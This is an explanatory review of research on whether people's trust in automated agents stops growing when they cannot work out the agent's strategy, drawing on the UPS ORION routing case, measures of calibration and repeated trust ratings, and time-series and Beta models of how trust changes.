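# Does trust in an automated agent stop growing when users cannot work out its strategy?

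## What does it mean for trust to stall, and what makes a strategy opaque?

Research on trust in automation examines people's attitudes towards machines that make decisions or carry out tasks for them, and how people then use those machines. It spans engineering psychology, human-computer interaction and robotics, and began in earnest in the 1980s. Since then, researchers have studied why people rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, describes both cases. People usually learn how far to trust a machine by watching it work. It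 is less clear what happens when they can see the results but cannot tell how the machine chooses its actions.

By 2016, the parcel company UPS was using routing software called ORION to give most of its roughly 55,000 American drivers a delivery sequence every morning. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a demonstration ride on which the sequence took the driver past several houses with parcels due, because coming back later in the day cost less overall. A UPS director explained that the extra stops might have ruled out a more efficient choice or put other delivery promises at risk. On the road, drivers saw only the order of stops and not the reasoning behind it, although kiosks at the depot let them preview the route and learn more about the algorithm.

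UPS expected the software to save $300–400 million a year, but the savings per driver are small. The director calculated that cutting one mile per driver per day saves the company $50 million a year. A driver with 120 stops may well not notice one mile. The savings that convinced head office were therefore probably hard for drivers to see, while the odd detours were obvious.

*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), an account from inside the company, describes how an earlier version of ORION failed outright. UPS had trained a generation of drivers to follow a "base route", a regular path through their territory, and adjust it by judgement. The first ORION routes followed no consistent pattern from day to day, and after months of trying them out by car, the test team concluded that drivers could not use them. Lost trust may not explain the failure, because the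 routes also ignored how workers had loaded the van, scheduled business deliveries too late in the day and relied on inaccurate maps. The engineers corrected the map data and used past deliveries to limit how early or late in the sequence each customer could come. These limits brought the routes closer to what drivers knew, which Holland and colleagues say made it easier for drivers to adjust. The case does not show how much of the improvement came from better routes and how much from more familiar ones.

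### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define *trust* as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by relying on it. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as accepting advice, delegating a task or skipping a check. Lee and See draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. This sequence can fail at several points. A driver who has a low opinion of ORION may follow it because a supervisor expects it, and an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on.

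*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the agent's actual trustworthiness. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, trace the idea to Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a human supervisor must learn to set trust at the level the agent merits and then use the agent accordingly. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust while people use an AI system, turns this into a subtraction:

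Δ = H − M

Here H is an estimate of the person's trust, M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, and Δ is the gap between them at a given moment. The designer sets a tolerance for this gap, which should be narrower in riskier settings. A person whose gap is within the tolerance counts as well calibrated. Beyond that tolerance, a positive gap is over-trust and a negative gap is under-trust.

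Trust can closely match an agent's trustworthiness by accident. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust *warranted* only if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts an excellent system because of its attractive interface has the right level of trust for the wrong reason, and would trust it just as much if it got worse. Their test is to change the system's real ability and see whether trust changes. Lee and See use the related term *resolution* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes better from worse automation. A user who rates every agent 60 out of 100 shows no resolution, but will look perfectly calibrated when an agent happens to deserve a 60.

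Researchers use terms for trust loosely. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of "appropriate trust". *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. A reported improvement in calibration may therefore reflect only a change in users' behavior.

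### What a user fails to read

*Capability* is how well an agent performs its task. *Strategy* is the rule or pattern by which it chooses its actions. An agent can be highly capable even when its strategy is hard to recognize. In a grid-search experiment reported in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), one agent went directly to every target, yet its path looked much like random wandering.

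An *opaque strategy* is one that the user cannot infer from the agent's behaviour or statements. The same software can therefore be opaque to one person and fairly clear to another. UPS's route planners had maps and arrival estimates that drivers lacked, and Holland and colleagues report that planners came to understand how the base route affected ORION's output well enough to improve that route. They did not need to know the algorithm's details, which UPS keeps as a trade secret.

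Robotics has more exact terms. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates *predictability*, where an observer infers the action from the goal, from *legibility*, where the observer infers the goal from the action. A robot is predictable to the extent that it moves as someone who knows its goal would expect, and legible to the extent that its movements quickly show what it intends. If a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two, observers expect a straight reach, but a reach that swings wide to the right shows sooner which cup the arm is heading for. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds that a clear goal does not guarantee predictable motion, since abrupt replanning can still defy expectations. ORION's drivers are in roughly that position,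 because they know what the software is for but are still surprised by the next stop.

Legibility in the original sense concerns goals. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) widens it to other facts about an agent that an observer might infer, and a strategy can be one of them. Suppose the observer has several candidate strategies in mind and revises their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

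P(strategy | actions) ∝ P(actions | strategy) × P(strategy)

The left side is the probability of a candidate after the observer has seen the actions. It increases with how well the candidate explains the actions and how plausible it was beforehand. Under this rule, a strategy can stay opaque if several candidates explain the actions equally well, so that further observation doesn't help distinguish them, or if the true strategy is not among the candidates. A driver who considers only "nearest house next" and "arbitrary order" will see the skipped houses and settle on "arbitrary order", although the software is following a strict rule about the cost of the whole day. The 2021 paper allows for observers who form new hypotheses when surprised, which is one way an opaque strategy could become readable with practice.

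### Performance, process and purpose

A user who cannot work out an agent's strategy may still have other grounds for trusting it. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past record and reliability. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. For an ORION driver, performance might be the hour at which the day ends and the number of late parcels. Process is the rule that leaves some houses until the afternoon. Purpose is the company's wish to cut miles, which may or may not reassure the driver.

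An opaque strategy hides an agent's process but leaves its performance visible. It need not hide the agent's purpose, since people can know what UPS wants from the algorithm without understanding how it works. Lee and See count predictability as part of performance, so an agent that keeps surprising people may also lose some trust on that ground, however good its results. People who cannot see the process still form beliefs about it. Lee and See describe how people draw inferences between performance, process and purpose. For example, a good record suggests a sound method, and knowing the method lets people estimate how the machine will do in a new case. They add that trust that rests on only one of these grounds can be fragile.

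Jacovi and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with the example of a doctor. Patients may trust her because she cites respectable studies for her claims, which they call *intrinsic* trust, or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses, which they call *extrinsic* trust. Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the real reasoning and that it agree with what the user already considers sound. People can therefore lose trust in an agent whose strategy they fully understand, if they think the strategy is foolish. Extrinsic trust depends on whether past cases resemble future ones. A driver who has seen ORION do well in October has little basis for judging how it will perform in December, when parcel volume often doubles.

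*Transparency* is information given to the user about the agent's intent, reasoning, confidence or limits, so it covers more than the agent's strategy. Cancro and colleagues list seven kinds, including similar past cases, the influence of each input, a confidence estimate, historic performance and the logic behind a recommendation. Confidence estimates and success rates describe the agent's performance, while the logic, or a statement of what change in the input would have altered the output, describes its process. An agent can therefore give users plenty of information about its performance and still be opaque. Cancro and colleagues also note that users who know an agent was 99% accurate in testing still cannot tell whether it is wrong in the case at hand.

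### Two curves, four outcomes

*Trust dynamics* refers to how trust changes from one interaction to the next. Trust *stalls* when it stays flat over repeated interactions even though the agent's record would justify a rise. A trust curve alone cannot identify a stall because it does not show whether the agent's record justifies more trust.

Suppose users rate their trust in an agent from 0 to 100. For simplicity, suppose also that the right rating equals the percentage of tasks the agent gets right, and that any rating within 5 points of it is well calibrated. Some users work with an agent that is right 90% of the time and others with one that is right 60% of the time. After ten tasks, all of them rate their trust at 60.

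| Outcome | Agent is right | Trust after 10 tasks | Trust after 50 tasks | Final gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justified plateau | 60% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Unjustified stall | 90% | 60 | 60 | −30 |
| Justified growth | 90% | 60 | 88 | −2 |
| Growth beyond what the agent deserves | 60% | 60 | 88 | +28 |

The table has only two curves, one flat and one rising. The flat curve is exactly right for the weaker agent and 30 points too low for the stronger. The rising curve is nearly right for the stronger agent, but too high for the weaker one by a margin that grows with every step. A feature that raised everyone's trust by 25 points would help the stalled user, whose trust is too low, but harm the user on the plateau, whose trust is already right. A study that reports only ratings can show whether trust rises, but not whether it comes to match what the agent deserves.

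Early on, trust could reasonably fail to grow because the user has seen too little evidence. An agent that is right 60% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting at least nine of its first ten tasks right, so a cautious user might put a good start down to luck. After about 45 successes in fifty tasks, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and a lack of evidence can't justify trust staying flat.

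### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The claim that opacity holds trust back has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, opacity *stops* growth, so further good results no longer raise trust while the strategy stays unreadable. Trust in an opaque agent that is right 90% of the time would still be at 60 after fifty tasks, and after two hundred, while trust in an equally capable agent with a readable strategy climbed to 88. In the weak form, opacity *slows* growth or *lowers the level* that trust reaches. Trust in the opaque agent might be at 75 after fifty tasks, and might then either keep rising to 88 or settle at 75. An experiment that ends at fifty tasks may not distinguish these outcomes. Settling at 75 would also be a stall by the definition above, but one that came after the agent's record had already raised trust considerably.

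The two forms call for different evidence. A steady rise in trust towards an agent that remains opaque counts against the strong form but not the weak one. A lower average rating for opaque agents fits the weak form but says little about growth, because users may have started lower and risen just as fast. Testing either form also requires a comparison agent of equal capability. Otherwise, the effects of poor results may be mistaken for effects of the strategy, as could easily happen in the first ORION trials. Trust may also stay flat for reasons unrelated to strategy. Lee and See observe that people seldom use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust is unlikely to grow.

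## How do experiments measure trust while it is changing?

Most experiments on trust in automation have measured it once, with a questionnaire after the last task. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call this the snapshot view. A single measurement cannot show whether trust has stopped growing. A final rating of 60 could come from a user whose trust has stayed at 60 for the last forty tasks, one whose trust is still rising, or one whose trust has just dropped from 85.

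A final rating also does not weigh every part of a session equally. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. The arm succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Everyone saw the same videos, but in one of three orders. Afterwards, people who had seen the failures last gave the robot an average trust score of 2.59 out of 7, compared with 3.68 for those who had seen them first and 3.65 for those who had seen them in the middle. But the three groups' average ratings of the robot's competence, taken straight after each video, did not differ significantly.

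Luebbers and colleagues attribute this to a memory bias towards recent events. Calling it a bias may be too harsh, since someone who has watched a robot get steadily worse has some reason to expect another failure. Either way, one late mistake could make it look as if trust had stalled when it had been growing steadily. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues had already warned in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013) that trust ratings taken after a run hide changes during it.

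### Asking again and again

The simplest way to measure changing trust is to ask people to rate it after every trial. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid. After each of 40 trials, they moved a slider between "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. People in the laboratory finished in about nine minutes, so they gave a rating roughly every 13 seconds. The ratings give 39 changes in trust for each person, enough to draw a curve.

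In their grid-search experiment, Dekarske and colleagues asked participants to rate three statements from 1 to 9 after each trial: "I am familiar with the autonomous searcher's strategy", "The autonomous searcher is reliable" and "I trust the autonomous searcher". A single trust rating does not show why trust changed. With all three ratings, researchers can check whether trust stays flat while users recognise that the agent is reliable but still don't know its strategy. The team chose to run 63 trials because people in pilot tests lost interest in longer sessions.

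Dekarske and colleagues adapted their statements from the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 measures, found that this scale was the most used published questionnaire. It has twelve items, too many to repeat every few seconds. McGrath, Lack and colleagues therefore cut it to three in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). The three items cover the user's confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the user can trust it. In one of their tests, people read a short story about a phone-plan assistant that had served them either well or badly. Average trust on the short form was 5.22 out of 7 for the good assistant and 2.66 for the bad one, a wider gap than on the full scale. Each person answered only once, so the test does not show how well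 the short form works when someone answers it thirty times.

The choice of questionnaire items matters more than usual when an experiment studies opacity. The full scale includes "I am familiar with the system", and people may well rate that item low for an agent whose strategy baffles them, even if they trust it. Part of any difference in the total score would then come from the wording. McGrath and colleagues found that this item correlated most weakly with the rest of the scale, and their short form leaves it out. The short form is therefore a better measure of trust here, but researchers who use it need a separate question about the strategy.

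Repeated questions can also change the answers. Kohn and colleagues note that stopping people to question them alters the task and can make them perform worse. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, add that ratings make users conscious of how much they trust the system. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people scored higher on a trust scale when the positive items came first. Asking about strategy before every trust rating might also prompt people to look for a strategy they would otherwise have ignored. A bored participant who remembers leaving the slider at 60 may leave it there again, and the ratings would then look as if trust had stopped growing.

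Some methods interrupt users less. Kohn and colleagues describe one from Desai's work in which users report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), 65 people directed a robot arm in a simulated space station and could move a trust slider whenever they liked. They said afterwards that the robot's performance had guided their ratings, but neither its performance nor their level of trust explained much about when participants moved the slider. An untouched slider is therefore hard to interpret, because the user's trust may be steady or the user may just be busy.

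### Watching what people do

Researchers can record reliance instead of asking questions. Kohn and colleagues distinguish *compliance*, where the user acts on a recommendation or an alarm, from *passive reliance*, where the user leaves the machine to carry on. Experiments also record how often people delegate a task, take back control or double-check a result. Researchers can collect these data on every trial without pausing the task.

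Behaviour is an imperfect measure of trust because people also have other reasons for what they do. A busy operator may accept advice for lack of time to question it, and a cautious one may check a trusted machine because an error would have serious consequences. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust ratings and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a study in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Their ratings and behaviour differed so much that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

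Reliance also tends to change in jumps. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) assumes that people hand over a task when they think the agent is more likely to succeed than they are. A user who puts her own chance of success at 70% would still do every task herself as her estimate of the agent's chance rose from 40% to 65%. Once that estimate passed 70%, she would delegate every task, and a further rise to 95% would not change her behaviour. Her trust could therefore grow on either side of 70% without affecting how often she delegates. Real users are less consistent than this, but a flat acceptance rate alone is poor evidence that trust has stopped growing.

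### Signals from the body and brain

Researchers can use sensors to record users continuously without asking them questions, but most of the signals are not specific to trust. Skin conductance and heart rate also respond to stress and mental workload, so if an opaque agent is tiring to work with, a researcher could mistake signs of that effort for low trust.

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of sensor to record heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. On four separate days they worked with four versions of it, which were right 67% or 84% of the time and used either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds the task paused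 so that participants could rate their trust on a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings. After each six-minute trial, they filled in the full Jian scale. The slider ratings accounted for about 72% of the variation in Jian scores, which gives some support to measuring trust with a single question.

The team then trained a statistical model to estimate the slider ratings and tested it on trials left out of the training data. It predicted about 64% of the variation in those ratings, with a typical error of 13 points on a 100-point scale. That error is nearly half the size of a rise in trust from 60 to 88. The sensors alone don't account for this accuracy, because the model also used mouse clicks, personality questionnaires and the trial number. Its training data also included other trials by the same person on the same day, so it could score well by learning roughly where each person keeps the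 slider, without following slow growth closely. It did worse on people who were not in the training data, and it followed large swings in trust less well than steady ratings. Because it was trained on slider ratings, it would also reproduce any distortion that repeated questioning had caused.

Stites and colleagues looked for a more specific signal in brain activity. Volunteers wore electrodes while they watched a simulated algorithm identify the middle letter in rows such as HHSHH. When the algorithm made a mistake, the recording showed a late positive wave, which was larger if the algorithm was right 90% of the time than if it was right 60% of the time. This difference may only reflect surprise at a rarer event. The size of the wave tracked trust ratings only when the algorithm was biased and right 60% of the time, and in that condition a larger wave went with lower trust. The study extended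 an earlier experiment by de Visser and colleagues, which had found that a different brain response to errors grew with trust. Stites and colleagues acknowledge that no known brain response is specific to trust in automation. A response to errors would also be poorly suited to detecting a stall, in which trust fails to rise over a long run of successes.

### The area under the trust curve

Researchers can summarise a series of trust ratings as the *area under the trust curve*, the total trust accumulated over the session. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) describes a version that sums yes-or-no reports of trust over time. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) calculated the average area from ratings collected during the interaction. They concluded that it captures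 trust across the whole experience better than a questionnaire at the end.

Suppose two users work with the same agent, which is right 90% of the time, and rate their trust after every ten tasks.

| User | Task 10 | Task 20 | Task 30 | Task 40 | Task 50 | Area | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2,400 | 60 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 1,600 | 40 |

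The area is the sum of the strips between neighbouring ratings. Ben's first strip is ten tasks wide and averages 25 points high, so its area is 250. His four strips total 1,600, and dividing by the 40 tasks between the first and last ratings gives an average of 40. A final questionnaire would show no difference between Ben and Anna, but the area shows that Ben trusted the agent much less during the tasks.

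The area under the trust curve does not show whose trust has stalled. Anna has the larger area, but her trust is stuck 30 points too low, while Ben's is still rising. If Ben's five ratings came in the opposite order, his trust would fall from 60 to 20, but his area would still be 1,600. The area summarizes a whole experience well, as it was designed to, but detecting a stall requires examining the slope.

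### Scoring calibration

Neither the slope nor the area shows whether users trust the agent too much or too little. Researchers can subtract the agent's success rate from the user's rating, but a user who sets the slider to 80 may not expect the agent to succeed 80% of the time. Researchers can also compare how often users accept correct advice with how often they reject wrong advice.

Suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them correct. Carla accepts 76 of the correct pieces and 4 of the wrong ones, while David accepts 64 of the correct pieces and 16 of the wrong ones. Both accept 80 pieces in total, matching the aid's 80% accuracy, so both look perfectly calibrated on the overall rate. But Carla accepts 95% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice, while David accepts 80% of each, so his acceptance is unrelated to whether the aid is right.

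Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people or machines pick out signals from noise, expresses the difference as a single number:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Carla's d′ is about 2.5 and David's is 0. Okamura and Yamada used the same index to compare groups of users in a drone-inspection task.

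The picture-recognition task of Yang, Schemanske and Searle suits this kind of scoring because participants answered once before they saw the advice and once after. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The advice contradicts the first answer in four of them, and only those four show whether the user will defer to it. A user accepts good advice by switching from a wrong answer to the correct one, and rejects bad advice by keeping a right answer when the advice is wrong.

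The score partly measures the user's own skill, since someone who knows the answer can spot bad advice without understanding the aid. Okamura and Yamada take that skill into account by defining over-trust as leaving a task to the agent when the user would do it better. Their simulated drone found potholes with 90% accuracy in good weather and 50% in bad, and they designed the road images so that people would average more than 75% by eye. Choosing the automatic inspection in bad weather therefore counted as a sign of over-trust. Researchers can apply this test to each choice to track how calibration changes during a session, provided they have a good estimate of how well people do alone.

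### What a stall caused by opacity would look like

To blame a stall on opacity, researchers need an opaque agent and a readable one whose results match trial by trial, not only on average, because the order of successes and failures affects ratings, as the robot-arm videos showed. Every user should see every result, including those who would rather do the task themselves. The ratings then have to continue over many trials. A simple model of the results is:

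trust = a + b·n + c·O + d·(O × n)

In this formula n is the number of trials completed, and O is 1 for the opaque agent and 0 for the readable one. The term a is the starting level of trust in the readable agent and b is its growth per trial. The term c is the difference in starting level for the opaque agent, and d is the difference in growth. Suppose both agents are right 90% of the time and trust in the readable one rises from 55 after trial 10 to 85 after trial 60. Trust in the opaque agent might follow any of three courses:

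| Effect of opacity | Trust after trial 10 | Trust after trial 60 | Growth per trial | Average, if the line is straight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower level only | 40 | 70 | 0.6 | 55 |
| Slower growth | 55 | 70 | 0.3 | 62.5 |
| Stall | 55 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

Comparing only final ratings would not distinguish the first two rows, and comparing only averages would not distinguish the first from the last. Evidence for a stall comes from the slopes, with b clearly positive and b + d close to zero. Real trust curves bend, and users who start near the top of the scale have little room to rise, which is one reason to fit time-series or Bayesian models instead of straight lines. Researchers would also have to confirm that the opaque agent stayed opaque, for instance by asking people to predict its next move. Asking a separate group would be safer, because the question could prompt participants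 in the main task to try to work out the agent's strategy. Another group that rated its trust only a few times would show whether frequent rating had flattened the curve.

Dekarske and colleagues came close to this design. They varied ability and strategy separately, and everyone in the same group saw the same sequence of trials. But three levels of ability and three strategies make nine combinations, so each participant saw a given combination only about seven times, which is not many for measuring how fast trust changes. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a study that keeps every outcome correct but varies whether the assistant steps in as the user prefers. Participants read logs of a simulated week with the assistant and rate their trust at days 2, 4 and 7. The study does not vary whether the assistant's strategy is readable. Its instructions also tell participants to consider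 understandability when rating trust, so they might rate an opaque agent lower for that reason alone.

Even a clear difference in slope would show only whether opacity limits the growth of trust. To find out whether readability makes trust more accurate, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with two agents that are right 60% of the time and see whether trust in the readable one still rose to 85.

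## How does trust normally change with experience?

Most people's trust in an agent eventually levels off, even when they fully understand the agent. Flat trust ratings therefore suggest a stall only if trust stopped growing earlier, or at a lower level, than it normally would for an agent with the same track record.

### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

Yang and colleagues list three patterns in how trust changes. *Continuity* means that trust after one trial depends heavily on trust after the previous trial. *Negativity bias* means that failures lower trust more than successes raise it. *Stabilisation* means that an average person's trust settles over repeated interactions with the same automation.

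In their picture-recognition experiment, correct advice raised trust by an average of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale when people used it to fix a wrong first answer, but by only 1.2 when they had already answered correctly. Wrong advice had a larger effect, lowering trust by an average of 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer to follow it and 3.7 when they kept their own answer. Two users can therefore see the same record of advice and end up with different levels of trust because one of them needed the help more. For this reason alone, an expert's trust in an aid may grow slowly.

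After 40 trials, these small steps had brought average trust to 57 in an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 in one that was right 80% of the time and 82 in one that was right 90% of the time. The same people averaged only 51, 54 and 65 on the Jian questionnaire, which they filled in at the end, so the measured level of trust also depends on the scale.

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, found all three regularities among professionals. Fifty licensed pharmacists compared photographs of pills with prescriptions, 200 times with help from an AI system. The system is normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose images on which it was right only about 79% of the time. A correct prediction changed trust by 2.98 points on average and an incorrect one by 15.80. The gap is wider than in the picture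 task, perhaps because pharmacists can usually see when the system is wrong. The changes also shrank with repetition, which is partly why trust settled. Each further error changed trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, and each further correct prediction by about 0.04 points less.

Trust in an agent with an undisclosed strategy can level off because the agent's performance gives users no reason to trust it more. In *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*, Maier, Menold and McComb (2022) had 45 people invest money over 30 simulated days. Participants could hand any share of it to an automated adviser, but were not told how it picked stocks. As the days passed, fewer people changed the share they gave the adviser, and the average share rose by only about 4.5 percentage points over the whole session. The researchers had set the adviser's chance of doing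 worse than the participant equal to the share of money it received, so someone who handed over 75% faced a 75% chance that the adviser would underperform. The adviser therefore underperformed more often when people trusted it with more money, which gave them no reason to keep raising the share. The experiment also had no adviser with a disclosed method for comparison, so it cannot show whether hiding the method limited trust.

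### Lee and Moray's time-series model

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an early and influential model of how trust changes. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Over three days they completed 60 trials, ten of them for training, and rated their trust out of ten after each. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at both faults.

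The model predicts trust after each trial from a handful of terms:

T(t) = a·T(t−1) + b₁·P(t) + b₂·P(t−1) + c₁·F(t) + c₂·F(t−1) + e(t)

- T(t) is trust after trial t, and T(t−1) is trust after the trial before. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the earlier trust carries over.
- P is how well the plant performed, and b₁ is the effect of its performance on the present trial.
- F is the size of any fault, or zero if there was none. Its coefficient c₁ is negative, because faults lower trust.
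- The terms b₂ and c₂ correct for the previous trial, whose effects T(t−1) already carries forward. They allow trust to recover from a fault faster or slower than a alone would imply.
- e(t) is whatever variation the other terms leave unexplained.

The model uses values from no earlier than the previous trial. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapted the model to combat flying, cites Moray's explanation that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Older events still affect trust because each trust level includes part of the previous one. If a is 0.6, and ignoring the correction terms, 60% of a fault's effect remains after one more trial, 36% after two and about 22% after three.

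The same arithmetic explains why trust stabilises. Suppose a is 0.6 and steady, fault-free performance adds 3.2 points per trial. Trust that starts at 4 out of 10 rises to 5.6, then 6.6, then 7.1, and approaches 8. It cannot go higher, because at 8 trust loses 3.2 points per trial, as much as good performance adds.

In Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, trust ratings alone did not explain how much operators used the automation. A later time-series model added operators' confidence in their own manual control and a fixed bias for each operator. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

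### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around the three regularities. It treats the user as keeping two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Predicted trust is the good share of the total:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed success weight, wˢ, to α, and each failure adds a fixed failure weight, wᶠ, to β. Strictly, the model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a spread of possible values between 0 and 1, and the fraction above is its average. The starting values of α and β represent what the user expected beforehand, and large values mean a firm opinion that takes many trials to change.

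A user who starts with α = 2 and β = 2 has a trust of 0.5. With a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 2, eight successes in a row raise α to 10 and trust to 10/12, or 0.83. One failure then raises β to 4 and lowers trust to 10/14, or 0.71. Trust was at the same level after the third success, so one failure has cancelled the gains from the last five. The user would need ten more successes in a row to get back to 0.83.

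Only part of this asymmetry comes from the heavier weight on failures. At a trust of 0.83, a ninth success would have added 0.013, about a ninth of the 0.119 lost after the failure. If successes and failures both had a weight of 1, the failure would still have lowered trust by 0.064, five times the gain from a success. When trust is already high, a failure lowers it more than a success raises it, even if the person weights both equally, so a large drop after a rare error does not prove bias.

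Over many trials, the starting totals stop mattering and trust approaches a plateau. For an agent with success rate r, Guo and Yang derive:

plateau = r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

Trust levels off at the agent's success rate if successes and failures have equal weight, and below that rate if failures count double and the agent sometimes fails. The table shows the effect of halving the success weight from 1 to 0.5 while the failure weight stays at 2. Trust is on a 0–100 scale, and failures are spread evenly over the session.

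| Agent | Success weight | Start | 10 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials | Plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 1 | 50 | 86 | 92 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Always right | 0.5 | 50 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 96 | 100 |
| Right 90% of the time | 1 | 50 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.5 | 50 | 62 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 69 |

If an agent never fails, halving the success weight only slows the growth of trust. Trust takes 20 successes to reach the level it previously reached in ten, but it still approaches 100. If the agent fails one time in ten, halving the weight also lowers the level at which trust plateaus, from 82 to 69, and further experience would not close that gap.

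The third row describes a user who has no problem with the agent, yet her trust rises only three points between trials 20 and 50. A researcher who began measuring at trial 20 might well call that a stall. Her trust levels off 8 points below the agent's success rate, which is mild under-trust if the right rating equals the success rate. With these illustrative weights, the formula gives plateaus of 54, 67 and 82 for aids that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues recorded averages of 57, 74 and 82 after 40 trials. The match may be partly luck, and 40 trials may be too few to reach a plateau, but it seems normal for trust to level off somewhat below the success rate.

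Guo and Yang tested their model on ratings from 39 people who had worked with simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. The test was fairly easy for both models, because each was given a person's first ten ratings and then a new one every ten trials. Guo and Yang attribute their model's advantage to how it handles experience. In Lee and Moray's model, a fault on trial 90 lowers trust by as much as the same fault on trial 5. In Guo and Yang's Beta model, the later fault lowers trust less because it is a smaller part of a longer history. This is a better fit for the pharmacists' shrinking reactions. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, keep linear rules but switch between them, so that good and bad performance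 can have different effects. They fitted their model to data from 51 people.

### No term for understanding

The inputs to Lee and Moray's model and the Beta model are outcomes: successes, failures, faults and output. None of them measures whether the user understands the agent. Suppose one agent searches a grid row by row and another jumps between cells in an order nobody can follow, but both succeed and fail on the same trials. For a given user, each model predicts the same trust curve for both agents.

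If opacity holds trust back, it must do so by changing the models' other parameters. Users might start with less trust in an agent whose strategy they can't work out, give it less credit for each success, or blame it more for each failure. The weak form of the claim, in which opacity slows the growth of trust or lowers the level it reaches, fits a reduced success weight like the one in the table. If opacity halved both weights, trust would grow more slowly but level off at the same point.

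In the strong form, further good results no longer raise trust, which corresponds to a success weight of zero in the Beta model. Trust would then stay flat after successes but drop a little at each failure, so trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time would drift downwards. Trust would stay completely flat only if the agent never failed or the user had also stopped reacting to failures. Researchers can also add strategy to a time-series model as a separate input. Dekarske and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, known as ARIMAX, to their grid-search data.

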